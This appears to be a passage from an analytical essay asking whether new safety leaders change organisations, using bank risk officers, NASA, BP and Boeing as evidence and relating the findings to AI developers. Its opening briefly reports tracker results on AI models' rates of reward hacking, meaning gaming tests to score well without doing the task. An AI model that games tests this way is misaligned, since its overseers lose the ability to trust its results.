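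Other ratings cover less. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores 12 companies' published frameworks against 65 criteria, some adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, which is useful for comparing what the companies promise. In December 2026 the AI safety company Gray Swan began publishing a tracker of how models behave on 17 tests. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of "reward hacking" (exploiting loopholes to score well without doing the task), at 0.8%, while the rate for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash was 62.8%.

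That is evidence about a product, and a careful company will probably make better products. But a company that ignores its safety staff could also get a low score by using a clever training method. Gray Swan's independence can also be questioned, because its co-founder and chief scientist, Zico Kolter, became chair of OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee in 2024. Gray Swan says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings.

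### Eight incidents, then four

Even an accurate count of incidents can mislead. Suppose a developer averages four safety incidents a year. After a year with eight, it replaces its head of safety, and the next year it has four. Incidents have halved under the new leader, but four is also the number to expect if nothing has changed. This is regression to the mean, the tendency of an extreme result to be followed by one closer to the average.

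If incidents happen independently and at a steady average rate of four a year, the chance of exactly k incidents in a year is e⁻⁴ × 4ᵏ / k!. If the new leader has no effect, the chances for their first year are as follows.

| Incidents in the next year | Chance if nothing has changed |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3 | 43% |
| 4 | 20% |
| 5 to 7 | 32% |
| 8 or more | 5% |

The new leader has a 95% chance of appearing to improve on the bad year and a 63% chance of appearing to cut incidents by at least half. Companies are most likely to replace a safety leader after a bad year, so such false successes should be common.

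Real success is hard to recognise for the same reason. If the new leader reduces the average from four incidents a year to two, a year with two incidents would be typical, but under the old average there was already a 24% chance of two or fewer. Six incidents over three years would be much better evidence, because the chance of so few at the old rate is about 5%. But AI developers rarely keep the same safety leader for three years without changing anything else.

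The number of incidents under a new leader should therefore be compared with the average of several earlier years, not with the worst year. A comparison with other companies that had an equally bad year but kept their leader would be even better. The underlying rate of incidents at an AI company is also unlikely to stay steady. As models become more capable and more people use them, incidents could rise even at a company that is getting more careful, so a flat count might indicate improvement.

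### When more incidents are good news

The opposite mistake is to treat a rising count as a failure. Suppose a company has 40 near misses a year, events that could have become serious incidents but didn't, and staff report 10% of them, so the company records four. A new leader then makes reporting easier and less risky. Near misses fall to 30 a year and staff report 40% of them, so the company records 12. The recorded count has tripled even though near misses have fallen by a quarter.

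Amy Edmondson found in the 1990s that nursing units with better leadership in American hospitals recorded more medication errors, apparently because nurses there were more willing to admit them. According to *Examining the effect of safety climate on accident risk through job stress*, Tahira Probst and colleagues found that accidents were more often under-reported where the safety climate was poor.

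Separating reports of minor problems from reports of serious harm helps, because serious harm is harder to hide. If near-miss reports rise while serious incidents stay level or fall, better reporting is a plausible explanation. If both rise, safety may be getting worse. New monitoring software or legal reporting duties can also raise the number of reports. Under the EU code, for instance, reports on serious incidents should include relevant patterns from monitoring, such as data on near misses.

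### Rival explanations

A real change in behaviour may still have nothing to do with the new leader. At least four other causes need checking.

| Rival explanation | What it could produce | What would help to test it |
|---|---|---|
| An earlier incident | More caution, whoever is in charge | Whether the caution began before the new leader arrived and lasted after the fear faded |
| A new law | New policies, reports and complaint channels | Whether other developers under the same law made similar changes |
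| A stronger model | More safeguards and delays under existing rules | Whether the company also became more careful with models of similar ability |
| A simultaneous restructuring | Different access to plans and decisions | Whether the change appeared only in teams with new managers |

All four were present at OpenAI in the summer of 2026: the Hugging Face attack, the reorganisation of the safety teams, the findings about Astra and a legal change. On 2 August, the European Commission was due to gain powers to enforce its rules for general-purpose models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

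### A checklist for judging cases

The same five questions apply to banks, NASA and AI developers. Readers will often be able to answer only some of them from the public record, and a missing answer isn't evidence that nothing changed.

1. **Incentives:** Did pay, promotion, computing power or standing change, and did the company deliver what it had promised?
2. **Decision rights:** Who gained or lost the power to approve, delay or stop something, and has anyone used that power when it was costly?
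3. **Practices:** What did staff outside the safety function do differently, especially close to a deadline, and who besides the company can confirm it?
4. **Timing:** When did the company decide on each change, and was that before the new leader arrived?
5. **Comparison:** How does the result compare with several earlier years, and with similar organisations that kept their leader?

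## Do chief risk officers make banks take less risk?

Banks offer the best statistical evidence on whether a senior safety post changes what a company does. A chief risk officer oversees risk across the whole bank. Many American banks created the post within about 15 years of one another, but gave it very different amounts of power. Their risk-taking is also recorded, because banks report their derivatives holdings to regulators and the daily share prices of listed banks reflect bad news.

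*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2012) covers 72 large American banks. In 1994, 40% of them had a chief risk officer or close equivalent, and by 2008 all of them did. The officer was among the five best-paid executives at 11% of the banks in 1994 and at 44% in 2009.

Most of this research is about creating or strengthening the post. It says much less about what happens when one officer replaces another.

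### More officers, riskier derivatives

*The Hazards of Expert Control* (Kim Pernell, Jiwook Jung and Frank Dobbin, 2017) examined the derivatives held by the 157 largest American banks between 1995 and 2010. A derivative is a contract whose value depends on something else, such as an interest rate or whether a company repays its debts. Banks with a chief risk officer were substantially more likely to use the riskiest kinds, which were credit derivatives, swaps and options traded privately instead of on an exchange. They were no more likely to use futures and forwards, which are older and safer.

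The University of Toronto, where Pernell worked, gave the example of JPMorgan, whose credit derivatives grew more than twentyfold between 2002, when it promoted a chief risk officer, and 2008. (The university put the 2002 figure at $366 million, but it was probably $366 billion, since banks file these figures in thousands of dollars.) The whole credit derivatives market grew very fast in those years, so JPMorgan's growth means little without the comparison across banks.

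Pernell and colleagues suggest two ways chief risk officers could have increased risk. One is that the officers had their own agenda. Risk managers had gained influence in the turbulent 1980s and lost it in the boom of the 1990s, when banks saw less need for caution. The risk managers responded by presenting themselves as people who could raise profits for a given amount of risk. According to Pernell, quoted by Newswise (2017), they saw derivatives as tools for bringing risk "up to the edge of allowable limits".

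The other mechanism is "organisational licensing". Psychologists use "moral licensing" to mean people's tendency to feel freer to do something bad after doing something good. Pernell and colleagues apply the idea to companies. Once a bank had put an expert in charge of risk, its trading desk managers may have policed their own risk-taking less.

We can't distinguish these mechanisms by looking at a bank's total holdings, because both would increase its holdings of risky derivatives. Even a weak officer could produce licensing, since traders only need to believe that somebody else is watching, whereas an officer with an agenda needs enough influence to carry it out. Interviews with traders, or records of which desks changed their behaviour first, would help distinguish the two mechanisms. Neither seems inevitable. Pernell points out that many Canadian banks also appointed chief risk officers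 before the 2008 crisis but had far less trouble with derivatives, and doesn't yet know why.

### Did the derivatives come first?

A bank might have hired a chief risk officer to prepare for trading more complex derivatives, which it already planned to do. In that case, hiring the officer would not have caused the added risk.

The results for futures and forwards count against the simplest version of this explanation, because a bank that was just getting bigger should have used more of those too. But a bank planning to move specifically into complex products would have had good reason to hire someone who understood them.

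Ellul and Yerramilli provide some support for this explanation. In their data, banks with larger derivatives trading operations tended to have stronger risk functions the following year, as one would expect if the trading led to the hiring. However, they don't report this link among those that held when they compared each bank with itself over time.

Changes in the law could also have produced both trends. The Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act of 1999 allowed banks into businesses that had been closed to them since the 1930s, and Ellul and Yerramilli found that risk functions strengthened most in the following year. A law that affects every bank at once can't by itself explain why banks with a chief risk officer differed from banks without one in the same year, but it could if the banks most eager to enter the new businesses also hired officers first. The most useful check would be whether the change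 at each bank began before its officer arrived, as Bertrand and Schoar tested for managers who changed companies.

Congress later created something closer to an experiment with the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010, which required banks with at least $50 billion in assets to have a chief risk officer and those with at least $10 billion to have a risk committee on the board. Some banks therefore created these posts because the law required it, not because of their own plans. Economists found that some measures of risk, including the risk of extreme losses, rose after banks appointed an officer, but their use of derivatives and expected rate of default did not. The new committees didn't make banks safer either. These results give no sign that the post alone reduces risk, but they also don't reproduce the rise in derivatives.

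### Rank and pay

Ellul and Yerramilli measured how strong a bank's risk function was, and not merely whether it had a chief risk officer. They combined six facts about each bank into an index for 1994 to 2009:

- whether it had a chief risk officer
- whether that person was an executive officer
- whether that person was among the five best-paid executives
- the officer's pay as a share of the chief executive's
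- whether any independent director on the board's risk committee had worked in finance
- whether that committee met more often than average

The study's main outcome was tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days each year, or about 12 days. The average across the sample was 4.7%.

Banks with a stronger risk function had lower tail risk the following year. A score one standard deviation higher on the index (0.28, slightly less than the gap between Citigroup and Bank of America in the table below) was associated with 5.4% lower tail risk in comparisons between banks, and 13.2% lower in comparisons of the same bank across years. On a bank's worst days, its shares would fall by about 4.4% or 4.1%, respectively, instead of 4.7%.

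They also found that banks with a stronger risk function in 2005 and 2006 had fewer bad loans, higher profits and better share returns in 2007 and 2008. The table lists six of the 72 banks, including those with the highest and lowest scores.

| Bank | Index, 2005–06 | What happened in the crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Wells Fargo | 1.27 (highest) | Bought Wachovia |
| JPMorgan Chase | 1.18 | Bought Bear Stearns and Washington Mutual's banking business |
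| Wachovia | 0.83 | Came close to collapse and sold itself to Wells Fargo |
| Bank of America | 0.79 | Needed extra government support in January 2009 |
| Citigroup | 0.48 | Needed extra government support in November 2008 |
| Corus Bankshares | 0.14 (lowest) | Its bank failed in September 2009 |

Pernell also named Wells Fargo and JPMorgan among the banks whose derivatives grew rapidly after they appointed chief risk officers, so the two banks look reckless in that study but careful in the other. Both descriptions could be fair, because a bank may use derivatives to pass risk to somebody else, or may understand them better than its rivals do. The link between risk functions and derivatives is also fragile. In an earlier version of their paper, Ellul and Yerramilli (2010) reported that banks with stronger risk functions traded fewer derivatives, but in the later version they found no significant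 link after allowing for the disproportionate trading of the very largest banks.

The strong risk functions may not have caused the lower tail risk. Comparing each bank with itself over time controls for traits that never change, such as a lasting culture of caution, but not for changes in the board's attitude to risk. A board that became more cautious might cut risk and promote the risk officer in the same year, which would make it look as if the promotion had caused the cut.

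To deal with this, Ellul and Yerramilli looked for something that would strengthen a bank's risk function without directly affecting its risk. They used the average rise in the index from 1998 to 2000 at other banks of similar size. If those banks strengthened their risk functions, the bank in question probably did too, for reasons unconnected with its own appetite for risk. Using only this part of the variation, they still found that banks with stronger risk functions had lower tail risk between 2001 and 2010. But the rise at similar banks was only a moderately good predictor of a bank's own rise, and banks of similar size may have had more in common than their risk functions. Ellul and Yerramilli conclude, reasonably, that changing attitudes to risk can't explain the whole result, though they believe these attitudes explain part of it.

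Another of their tests suggests that culture often determines the chief risk officer's standing. The banks that suffered most in the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk functions than other banks in the years that followed, and did not strengthen them any faster.

Ellul and Yerramilli also tried to separate the officer's effect from the board's. During the crisis, lower tail risk and fewer bad loans were associated mainly with better oversight by the board's risk committee, while the officer's relative pay was associated mainly with higher profits. Over the longer period, banks that paid their officer more had lower tail risk than other banks. But when they compared each bank with itself over time, neither the officer's pay nor the quality of board oversight had a significant effect alone. Their pay figures are rough, because companies disclose pay only for their five best-paid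 executives and they had to estimate the rest. Still, comparing each bank with itself is the closest of these tests to promoting a safety leader and changing nothing else, and it gives little reason to expect a large effect.

### Reporting to the board or to the chief executive

A chief risk officer may report to the chief executive, whose plans the officer is supposed to question. *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (Schmid, Aebi and Sabato, 2012) studied 372 American banks. For 85 of them, mostly larger ones, it recorded whether the chief risk officer reported to the board or to the chief executive in 2006. It compared the banks' share returns from July 2007 to December 2008. The table shows the estimates for the 85 banks after adjusting for differences such as size and capital.

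| Feature of the bank in 2006 | Difference in share return (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Risk officer reports to the board | +24 |
| Risk officer reports to the chief executive | −28 |
| Risk officer sits on the executive board | −4 (not statistically significant) |
| Board has a risk committee | −31 |
| Each yearly meeting of that committee | +5 |

These differences are very large, given that the average bank in this group lost 26% of its share value. Banks with a risk committee did worse than banks without one unless the committee met about seven times a year, and the average committee met about four times.

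But only seven of the 85 banks had a risk officer who reported to the board, and only six had one who reported to the chief executive. Results from groups this small could depend heavily on what happened to two or three banks. The other 72 banks are also a mixed comparison group, since some had risk officers who reported to somebody else and others may have had none.

Because Schmid and colleagues recorded the reporting lines before the crisis, the crisis can't have caused them. But they acknowledge that they had no good way to rule out a common cause. A cautious board might both insist on hearing from the risk officer directly and refuse to buy dangerous mortgage securities. The economist Karolin Kirschenmann (2011), discussing the paper at a conference in Helsinki, asked whether banks that took more risk were more or less likely to have good risk governance. Kirschenmann warned that the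 estimates would be biased if the adjustments did not fully capture how much risk a bank was taking.

The study also measured shareholders' losses, which aren't quite the same as the risk the bank took. I would be surprised if the reporting line alone accounted for 50 points of share value.

### The empty post at Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, after customers rushed to withdraw their deposits. It had no chief risk officer for about eight months of 2022. Fortune (2023) found in the bank's filings that Laura Izurieta had stepped down in April and left the company in October. Her successor, Kim Olson, started on 27 December, according to ThinkAdvisor's *SVB Had No Chief Risk Officer for Months* (2023).

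The vacant chief risk officer post was probably not the only cause of Silicon Valley Bank's failure. The Federal Reserve (2023) called the failure "a textbook case of mismanagement" in its April review, and said senior leaders had failed to manage basic interest-rate and liquidity risk. Liquidity risk is the danger of not having enough cash when customers want their money. The Federal Reserve also faulted the board for not holding those leaders to account, and its own supervisors for not acting forcefully enough.

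However, the bank made its worst decision before the vacancy, when it still had a chief risk officer. It put much of its new deposit money into long-term securities while interest rates were low, according to the Federal Reserve inspector general's *Material Loss Review of Silicon Valley Bank* (2023). Those securities lost value when rates rose in 2022.

A permanent chief risk officer might still have limited the damage during 2022 by pressing the bank to protect itself against further rate rises or to raise capital earlier. But the bank already had plenty of warnings. According to the Federal Reserve, it ended that year with 31 open supervisory findings, and an officer would have had to persuade the same executives and directors who had left those problems unsolved. Their neglect may also explain why the post stayed vacant for so long.

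JPMorgan's chief risk officer retired shortly before the financial crisis, and the chief executive, Jamie Dimon, did the job until the bank found a successor, according to American Banker's *Spotlight on Risk Role's Clout, Influence*. JPMorgan came through the crisis better than most of its rivals. In 2012 it had both a chief risk officer and a board risk committee, but a London trading operation still lost $6 billion, as Bank Director's *Do Risk Committees and Chief Risk Officers Make Banks Safer?* (2012) points out.

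One failure can show that a danger is real and suggest how it might come about, but not how often a vacancy leads to disaster or whether this bank would have survived if the post had been filled. ThinkAdvisor reports that an eight-month gap isn't entirely unusual, so presumably other banks have had similar gaps and survived. The official account may also change. The Federal Reserve has since begun a new review of the 2023 failures because its own staff conducted the first one quickly and with a limited scope.

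### From banks to AI developers

The evidence on rank probably carries over to AI developers in a weak form. Giving a safety leader a senior title is unlikely to do much unless the board is also competent and attentive. The evidence on reporting lines favours direct access to the board, which OpenAI's written rules don't guarantee its head of safety. That evidence bears only indirectly on whether AI safety should sit under research, because none of these studies isolated risk officers who reported to the head of trading, the closest equivalent. Jared Kaplan's two jobs at Anthropic, as chief science officer and Responsible Scaling Officer, look more like Dimon's arrangement at JPMorgan, which worked out well but is only one case and was intended to be temporary.

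Licensing could easily happen at an AI developer. After the company announces an impressive new head of safety, an engineer who notices a model behaving oddly during training may assume that the safety teams will catch it. One sign of this would be that people outside those teams report fewer problems after the appointment, even though the models behave no better. A new safety leader could also take on the risk officers' agenda. In trying to be useful to colleagues, the leader may become expert at getting models just under a danger threshold, much as bank risk officers learned to use all of an allowable limit.

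American AI developers have no close equivalent to bank supervisors. Supervisors can examine a bank's private records and order it to fix its risk management, and a bank that ignores its risk officer may have to answer to its supervisors. The outside assessors now working inside OpenAI and Anthropic can publish criticism but can't give orders. A safety leader at an AI developer therefore has less outside support than a risk officer of the same rank, although supervisors don't always use their powers in time, as happened with Silicon Valley Bank.

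AI developers' exposure is also much harder to measure. A bank can estimate what it would lose if interest rates rose by two percentage points, but nobody can make a similar calculation of what a new model might do after release. Anthropic's shares have traded on the Nasdaq only since 19 November 2026, so a researcher would need to wait about a year to calculate its tail risk as Ellul and Yerramilli did for banks. Even then, the result would mostly reflect dangers to shareholders, such as a price war, rather than harm to other people.

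Some risk departments work without precise measurements. Mikes, a Harvard researcher, distinguishes departments devoted to measuring risk from those that give top managers alternative scenarios and expert opinions on emerging dangers. AI safety leaders do some of both, but for the most severe risks they have to rely heavily on judgement. If executives trusted a new leader's judgement less than the last one's, an index like Ellul and Yerramilli's would not show the difference.

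## Did new safety leaders change NASA, BP and Boeing?

David Robinson wants AI labs to learn from nuclear power and aviation, where official accident inquiries have a long history. Investigators read internal emails and interview staff, so they can find out what bank statistics can't show, such as whether anyone in the safety office objected before an accident. NASA, BP and Boeing each created or strengthened a senior safety post after people died, and each later had another serious failure for investigators to examine.

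### NASA after Challenger

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings, meant to keep hot gas inside the booster rockets, had failed in the cold. Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study* reports that engineers at Morton Thiokol, which built the boosters, had advised against launching below 53°F. Their managers overruled them under pressure from NASA, and the shuttle took off at 36°F.

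By the summer of 1986, NASA had a new administrator, James Fletcher, and the head of the centre responsible for the shuttle's boosters retired. The Rogers Commission, the presidential inquiry into the Challenger accident, recommended an independent safety office whose head would report to the administrator and have direct authority over safety throughout the agency. Fletcher created the office that July and appointed George Rodney, from the aerospace company Martin Marietta, to run it.

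Rodney's authority did not match his rank. His office set policy, but safety staff at NASA's field centres still received most of their money from the programmes they were checking. Congress's auditors criticised this arrangement in 1990, but NASA kept it. In 1999 another review team found that the safety organisation was still not independent enough.

On 1 February 2003 the shuttle Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, killing another seven people. A piece of foam from the fuel tank had hit the left wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) traces the accident partly to the same organisational problems that the Rogers Commission had found 17 years earlier, including schedule pressure, poor communication and a weak safety system.

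The two accidents did differ in whether safety staff were included in the discussions. On the night before Challenger's launch, 34 people discussed the cold in a conference call, and nobody thought to invite a safety representative. In 2003, safety representatives attended the meetings about the foam, but they only listened and agreed. The reforms had brought safety staff into meetings but hadn't given them the means to challenge what they heard.

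### How unusual damage became normal

The sociologist Diane Vaughan began studying the Challenger launch expecting to find that managers had knowingly broken the rules. According to Columbia Magazine, the records instead showed that NASA had consistently followed its own decision procedures. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), Vaughan called the underlying problem the "normalisation of deviance", in which people gradually come to accept something that their own standards once ruled out.

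With the O-rings, this happened in small steps. The design didn't allow for any erosion of the seals. When hot gas first eroded one, engineers analysed the damage, decided the joint could tolerate it, and let the shuttle fly again. Later erosion then fell within past experience. Each safe landing seemed to confirm the analysis, so engineers could accept slightly worse damage next time. In January 1985, after three exceptionally cold nights on the launch pad, gas got past one seal and reached its backup. Engineers realised they needed data on cold weather, but they didn't expect such cold again soon and treated the work as a low priority.

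Much the same happened with the foam. The shuttle's designers hadn't expected foam to hit it, but technicians had to replace heat-resistant tiles after flights anyway, so managers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem. In October 2002 a large piece hit one of the boosters. Managers classified the problem as less serious than earlier strikes of this kind and postponed the deadline for fixing it until after Columbia's next and final flight.

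If Vaughan is right, replacing the managers who approved these flights would have done little by itself, because their successors would have inherited the same precedents and record of safe landings. A newcomer might notice the drift more easily than someone who had lived through it, but would still need the time and authority to reopen old decisions. Robinson's complaint about iterative deployment at OpenAI describes a similar danger, since every release without a disaster can become an argument for the next.

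Vaughan largely wrote the Columbia report's chapter comparing the two accidents, according to *Critical Issues in the History of Spaceflight* (2006), so the report doesn't independently confirm her theory. Hindsight also makes the warnings look clearer than they were. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board acknowledged that several trouble-free flights often followed a bad one, so engineers were getting mixed signals.

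### Why the board wanted more than a new office-holder

The board wrote that NASA's problems "cannot be solved simply by retirements, resignations, or transferring personnel". It thought removing people has great symbolic value but creates a false impression that the organisation has dealt with the problem. It still held individuals responsible for their actions, and wrote that leaders create a culture and have to change it.

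Money was a large part of its reasoning. A shuttle programme with a tight budget could "buy" less safety work from a NASA centre, and the safety experts' livelihoods depended on the programme they were judging. Safety staff therefore had little capacity to run their own analyses. In a meeting, they could either approve the programme's work or argue against people who nearly always had more information, and a braver head of safety would have had the same two options.

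The shuttle programme also controlled exceptions to its own technical rules, and the managers responsible for those exceptions were also responsible for cost and schedule. The board counted 4,222 components in the most critical categories, whose failure could destroy the shuttle and kill its crew. NASA had granted waivers for 3,233 of them, and more than a third of those waivers had not been reviewed in ten years. Warwick, in the aviation publication FlightGlobal, quoted board member Stephen Turcotte as saying that the programme "should not be deciding its own margins".

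Without independent evidence, engineers also faced the wrong burden of proof. After the foam hit Columbia, they asked for pictures of the wing. Managers wanted them to show the pictures were necessary, which they could hardly do without seeing the damage. Challenger's engineers likewise had to prove that a cold launch was unsafe, although NASA normally required proof that a launch was safe.

The board therefore recommended an independent technical authority. This body would be responsible for the technical requirements, have sole power to waive them, and verify that a shuttle was ready to launch. NASA headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for cost or schedule. The board also wanted the headquarters safety office to have its own budget and direct control over all the shuttle programme's safety staff.

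The board's main models came from the US Navy. Naval Reactors, which runs the Navy's nuclear propulsion programme, had accumulated more than 5,500 reactor-years without a reactor accident. It separates technical authority from the managers responsible for cost and schedule, and it also keeps its director for at least eight years. The Navy's record can't show how much of its safety is due to that separation and how much to long tenure, relentless training or the differences between submarines and spacecraft. The board also chose these organisations because they were safe, without checking whether less safe ones had similar structures.

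### What NASA did next

NASA reshuffled its shuttle managers, according to Universe Today's *NASA Shuffles Shuttle Management Team*, but Bryan O'Connor, head of safety since 2002, kept his job until 2011. The larger change was to the powers around his post. By April 2005, NASA officials said they had strengthened the safety office and set up an independently funded authority to enforce technical requirements and verify launch readiness, according to Government Executive's *Management Makeover* (2005).

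NASA gave this authority to individual experts called technical warrant holders. Headquarters paid for their work from a common pool, and they didn't report to programme managers. On questions of human safety, a warrant holder had as much authority as a programme manager, and either could take a disagreement to headquarters. But in 2006 the next administrator, Michael Griffin, moved the authority into the existing engineering departments at NASA's centres. Those departments were still outside the programmes' chain of command, so the change kept some of the independence the board wanted but not the separate network of experts.

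A launch decision in June 2006 gives some idea of how the new arrangements worked. O'Connor and the chief engineer, Chris Scolese, opposed launching the shuttle Discovery until engineers had redesigned another part of the tank's foam. Griffin overruled them, partly because the crew could shelter at the International Space Station if foam damaged the shuttle. O'Connor and Scolese recorded their objections but didn't appeal, and Discovery returned safely. Unlike engineers' worries in 1986 and 2003, their objections reached the people at the top, but Griffin still made the final decision.

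The shuttle flew 22 times after Columbia without losing another crew, but this is limited evidence that NASA had become safer. NASA had lost two shuttles in its first 113 flights, and if the risk had stayed at 2 in 113, the chance of 22 safe flights would still have been (111/113)²², or about 68%. A longer run of 87 successful missions after Challenger had also reassured people before Columbia was lost.

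NASA still uses technical authorities. NASA's *Office of Chief Engineer* describes separate lines of authority for engineering, safety and health, whose holders approve changes to the requirements they are responsible for. Yet many of the old complaints came back with Starliner, a capsule Boeing built to carry astronauts to the space station. On its first crewed flight, in June 2024, several thrusters failed and the crew temporarily lost full control. Spaceflight Now's *Independent report sharply criticizes NASA management, Boeing for troubled Starliner flight* (2026) quotes an unnamed worker who told investigators, "I stopped speaking up because I knew I would be dismissed."

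NASA acknowledged that its wish to have two companies carrying astronauts had influenced engineering and operational decisions. Its safety advisers also criticised it for not formally declaring a mishap during the Starliner flight. According to *Safety panel says NASA should have taken Starliner incident more seriously*, a declaration would have made the safety office responsible for the investigation. Without one, it was unclear for a long time who had the authority to decide. Wattles (2026) reported in *NASA designates botched Boeing Starliner test flight a 'Type A mishap'* that NASA initially let the programme that oversaw Starliner investigate itself.

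Still, NASA was cautious in the decision that mattered most for the crew. Boeing's managers were confident that Starliner could bring the astronauts home, but NASA sent it back empty and had the astronauts wait for a SpaceX capsule. They spent 286 days in space on a trip planned to last little more than a week. So NASA could still accept a long and embarrassing delay, even in a programme where some staff had given up on objecting.

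Jared Isaacman, who became administrator in December 2025, published the investigation two months later and gave the flight NASA's most serious mishap classification. The change was quick and visible, but NASA had commissioned the investigation before he arrived, and he was admitting a predecessor's mistakes, which is easier than delaying a launch of his own.

### BP after Texas City

An explosion at BP's Texas City refinery on 23 March 2005 killed 15 people and injured more than 170, according to the BP U.S. Refineries Independent Safety Review Panel. BP formed the panel, chaired by former secretary of state James Baker, on the recommendation of the US Chemical Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates chemical accidents.

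BP put a senior executive, John Mogford, in charge of a new group-wide safety and operations function and committed $1 billion to improving the refinery. Tony Hayward replaced John Browne as chief executive in 2007 and promised to focus "like a laser" on safe and reliable operations. The safety function could set standards and audit sites, but business unit managers kept most of the control over budgets and daily work.

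Baker's panel, which reported in January 2007, thought leadership mattered. Baker said BP's refineries would probably have been safer if Browne had led on process safety as visibly as he had on climate change, according to The Independent. Process safety means preventing fires, explosions and major leaks, as opposed to everyday injuries such as falls. The panel also found structural causes. BP gave refinery managers a lot of discretion without clearly defining what it expected of them on process safety, according to Fox News' *Report Cites Unsafe Conditions at BP Refineries Before Deadly Texas City Explosion*.

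BP had also relied on the wrong measure of safety. CBS News reported the panel's finding that BP took improving personal injury rates as a sign that process safety was acceptable. A refinery can have fewer cuts and sprains every year while its pressure valves corrode. An AI developer could make a similar mistake by treating a drop in its chatbot's offensive answers as evidence that the chatbot's most dangerous capabilities are under control.

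The panel recommended that an independent monitor report to BP's board for five years, and BP appointed one of the panel's members, Duane Wilson. Even so, in October 2009 the US workplace safety regulator proposed a then-record $87 million fine, largely because BP had not corrected hazards at Texas City as it had agreed to do after the explosion.

Six months later, on 20 April 2010, BP's Macondo well blew out in the Gulf of Mexico. The explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig killed 11 people and began the largest marine oil spill in history. Executives from BP and Transocean, which owned the rig, were visiting that day, partly to congratulate the crew on seven years without an injury that made someone miss a day's work. The presidential commission on the spill blamed management failures at BP and its contractors. The spill suggests that BP hadn't applied the lesson about process safety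 across the company, but it doesn't prove that the refineries had failed to improve, because drilling was a separate business that Baker's panel hadn't examined.

### BP after Deepwater Horizon

Bob Dudley replaced Hayward in October 2010. He created a Safety and Operational Risk division with its own experts inside BP's operating businesses. These experts reported through the division and not only to local managers, and they had authority to intervene in technical work. Mark Bly, who ran the division, had already been BP's head of safety and operations when the well blew out, so the company kept its safety leader and gave him considerably more power.

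Dudley also made safety and the management of operational risk the only basis for employees' performance bonuses in the last three months of 2010. Staff could probably guess that this wouldn't last, and in later years safety was one of several measures.

By its own count, BP had 74 process safety events in the most serious category, such as large leaks, in 2011. The number fell to 43 in 2012 and 20 in 2013, and stayed well below the 2011 level for the rest of the decade. The new division and the bonuses may have helped.

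But BP was also getting smaller. It sold tens of billions of dollars' worth of assets to pay for the spill, including the Texas City refinery in early 2013, so it had fewer places where something could leak. In a criminal settlement with the US government, it agreed to outside monitors for safety and ethics, and for more than a year the government barred it from new federal contracts. Any of these could explain part of the fall. The risk also remained, and in September 2022 a fire at a refinery BP operated in Ohio killed two workers.

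### Boeing's safety officer

Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Faulty sensor readings had caused flight-control software to push the planes' noses down repeatedly. Boeing's board set up an Aerospace Safety Committee and dismissed the chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg. His successor, David Calhoun, created the post of chief aerospace safety officer in January 2021 and gave it to Mike Delaney, a long-serving Boeing engineer.

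Delaney led Boeing's safety management system, its formal process for finding hazards and acting on them. The post came with high rank and access to senior executives, but Boeing doesn't appear to have published anything giving Delaney the authority to stop a production line or refuse a delivery. Factory managers still had delivery targets to meet.

The best evidence on Delaney's first three years comes from an expert panel that Congress ordered in 2020. The panel read more than 4,000 pages of company documents, conducted over 250 interviews and reviewed seven surveys, then reported to the FAA, the US aviation regulator, in February 2024. It found a "disconnect" between senior management and other staff on safety culture. Executives could describe the new safety system, but some employees doubted that they could use its reporting channels without retaliation. Koenig (2024) noted that safety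 training and procedures also kept changing, which confused people.

Some of those with doubts were Boeing employees who check aircraft on the FAA's behalf. Boeing had moved them under different managers to protect their independence. The panel considered this an improvement, but found that managers could still retaliate against them through pay and furlough rankings. An engineer in that position would have good reason to consider who sets their salary before deciding how much to trust a new safety officer.

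The FAA review panel had finished its work on Boeing before the accident that drew wide attention to its report. On 5 January 2024, the cover over an unused door opening blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. Nobody died. According to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’* (2024), the FAA said it would make sure that Boeing addressed the panel's 53 recommendations.

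Outsiders could see more change in the months after this accident than in the three years before it. The FAA capped 737 production and sent more inspectors into the factories. In March 2024, Boeing made safety and quality the basis for 60% of annual bonuses in its commercial aircraft business. It also reported that submissions to its internal reporting channel had risen by more than 500% from the year before. Delaney held the same post before and after the accident, so his appointment can't explain the timing. Fear, publicity and the regulator's actions explain it better, though he had helped to build the reporting channel that people used.

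Kelly Ortberg replaced Calhoun as chief executive in August 2024, and by the spring of 2025 Don Ruhmann, another Boeing engineer, had succeeded Delaney. In June 2025, the National Transportation Safety Board found that workers had removed the door panel to make a repair and put it back without four bolts. The Board blamed Boeing's failure to provide adequate training, guidance and oversight for this kind of work, and criticised the FAA for not catching a repeated problem.

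In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. It alleged that in one case a Boeing employee had pressed a colleague with delegated FAA authority to approve a plane that didn't meet requirements, so that Boeing could deliver it on schedule. The same month, the FAA let Boeing resume issuing some of its own airworthiness certificates, and in October it raised the production cap. The regulator evidently thought that Boeing's factories had improved since early 2024. Ruhmann had been in the job well under a year by then, while Ortberg, the cap and the extra inspectors had been in place longer.

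The evidence from Starliner, built by another part of Boeing, is less favourable. Investigators criticised both Boeing's and NASA's leaders in a report NASA released in February 2026. In July, NASA's inspector general attributed Starliner's long-running technical problems partly to overconfidence and unrealistic schedules, according to Lenta.ru's *Отчет о Starliner указал на проблемы Boeing* (2026). Boeing says it has made "significant cultural changes" on the Starliner team, but the capsule needs further redesign and won't carry astronauts again until 2028, according to Fortune's *NASA will try again with Boeing's space capsule after an earlier mission* (2026).

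### Alcoa's chief executive

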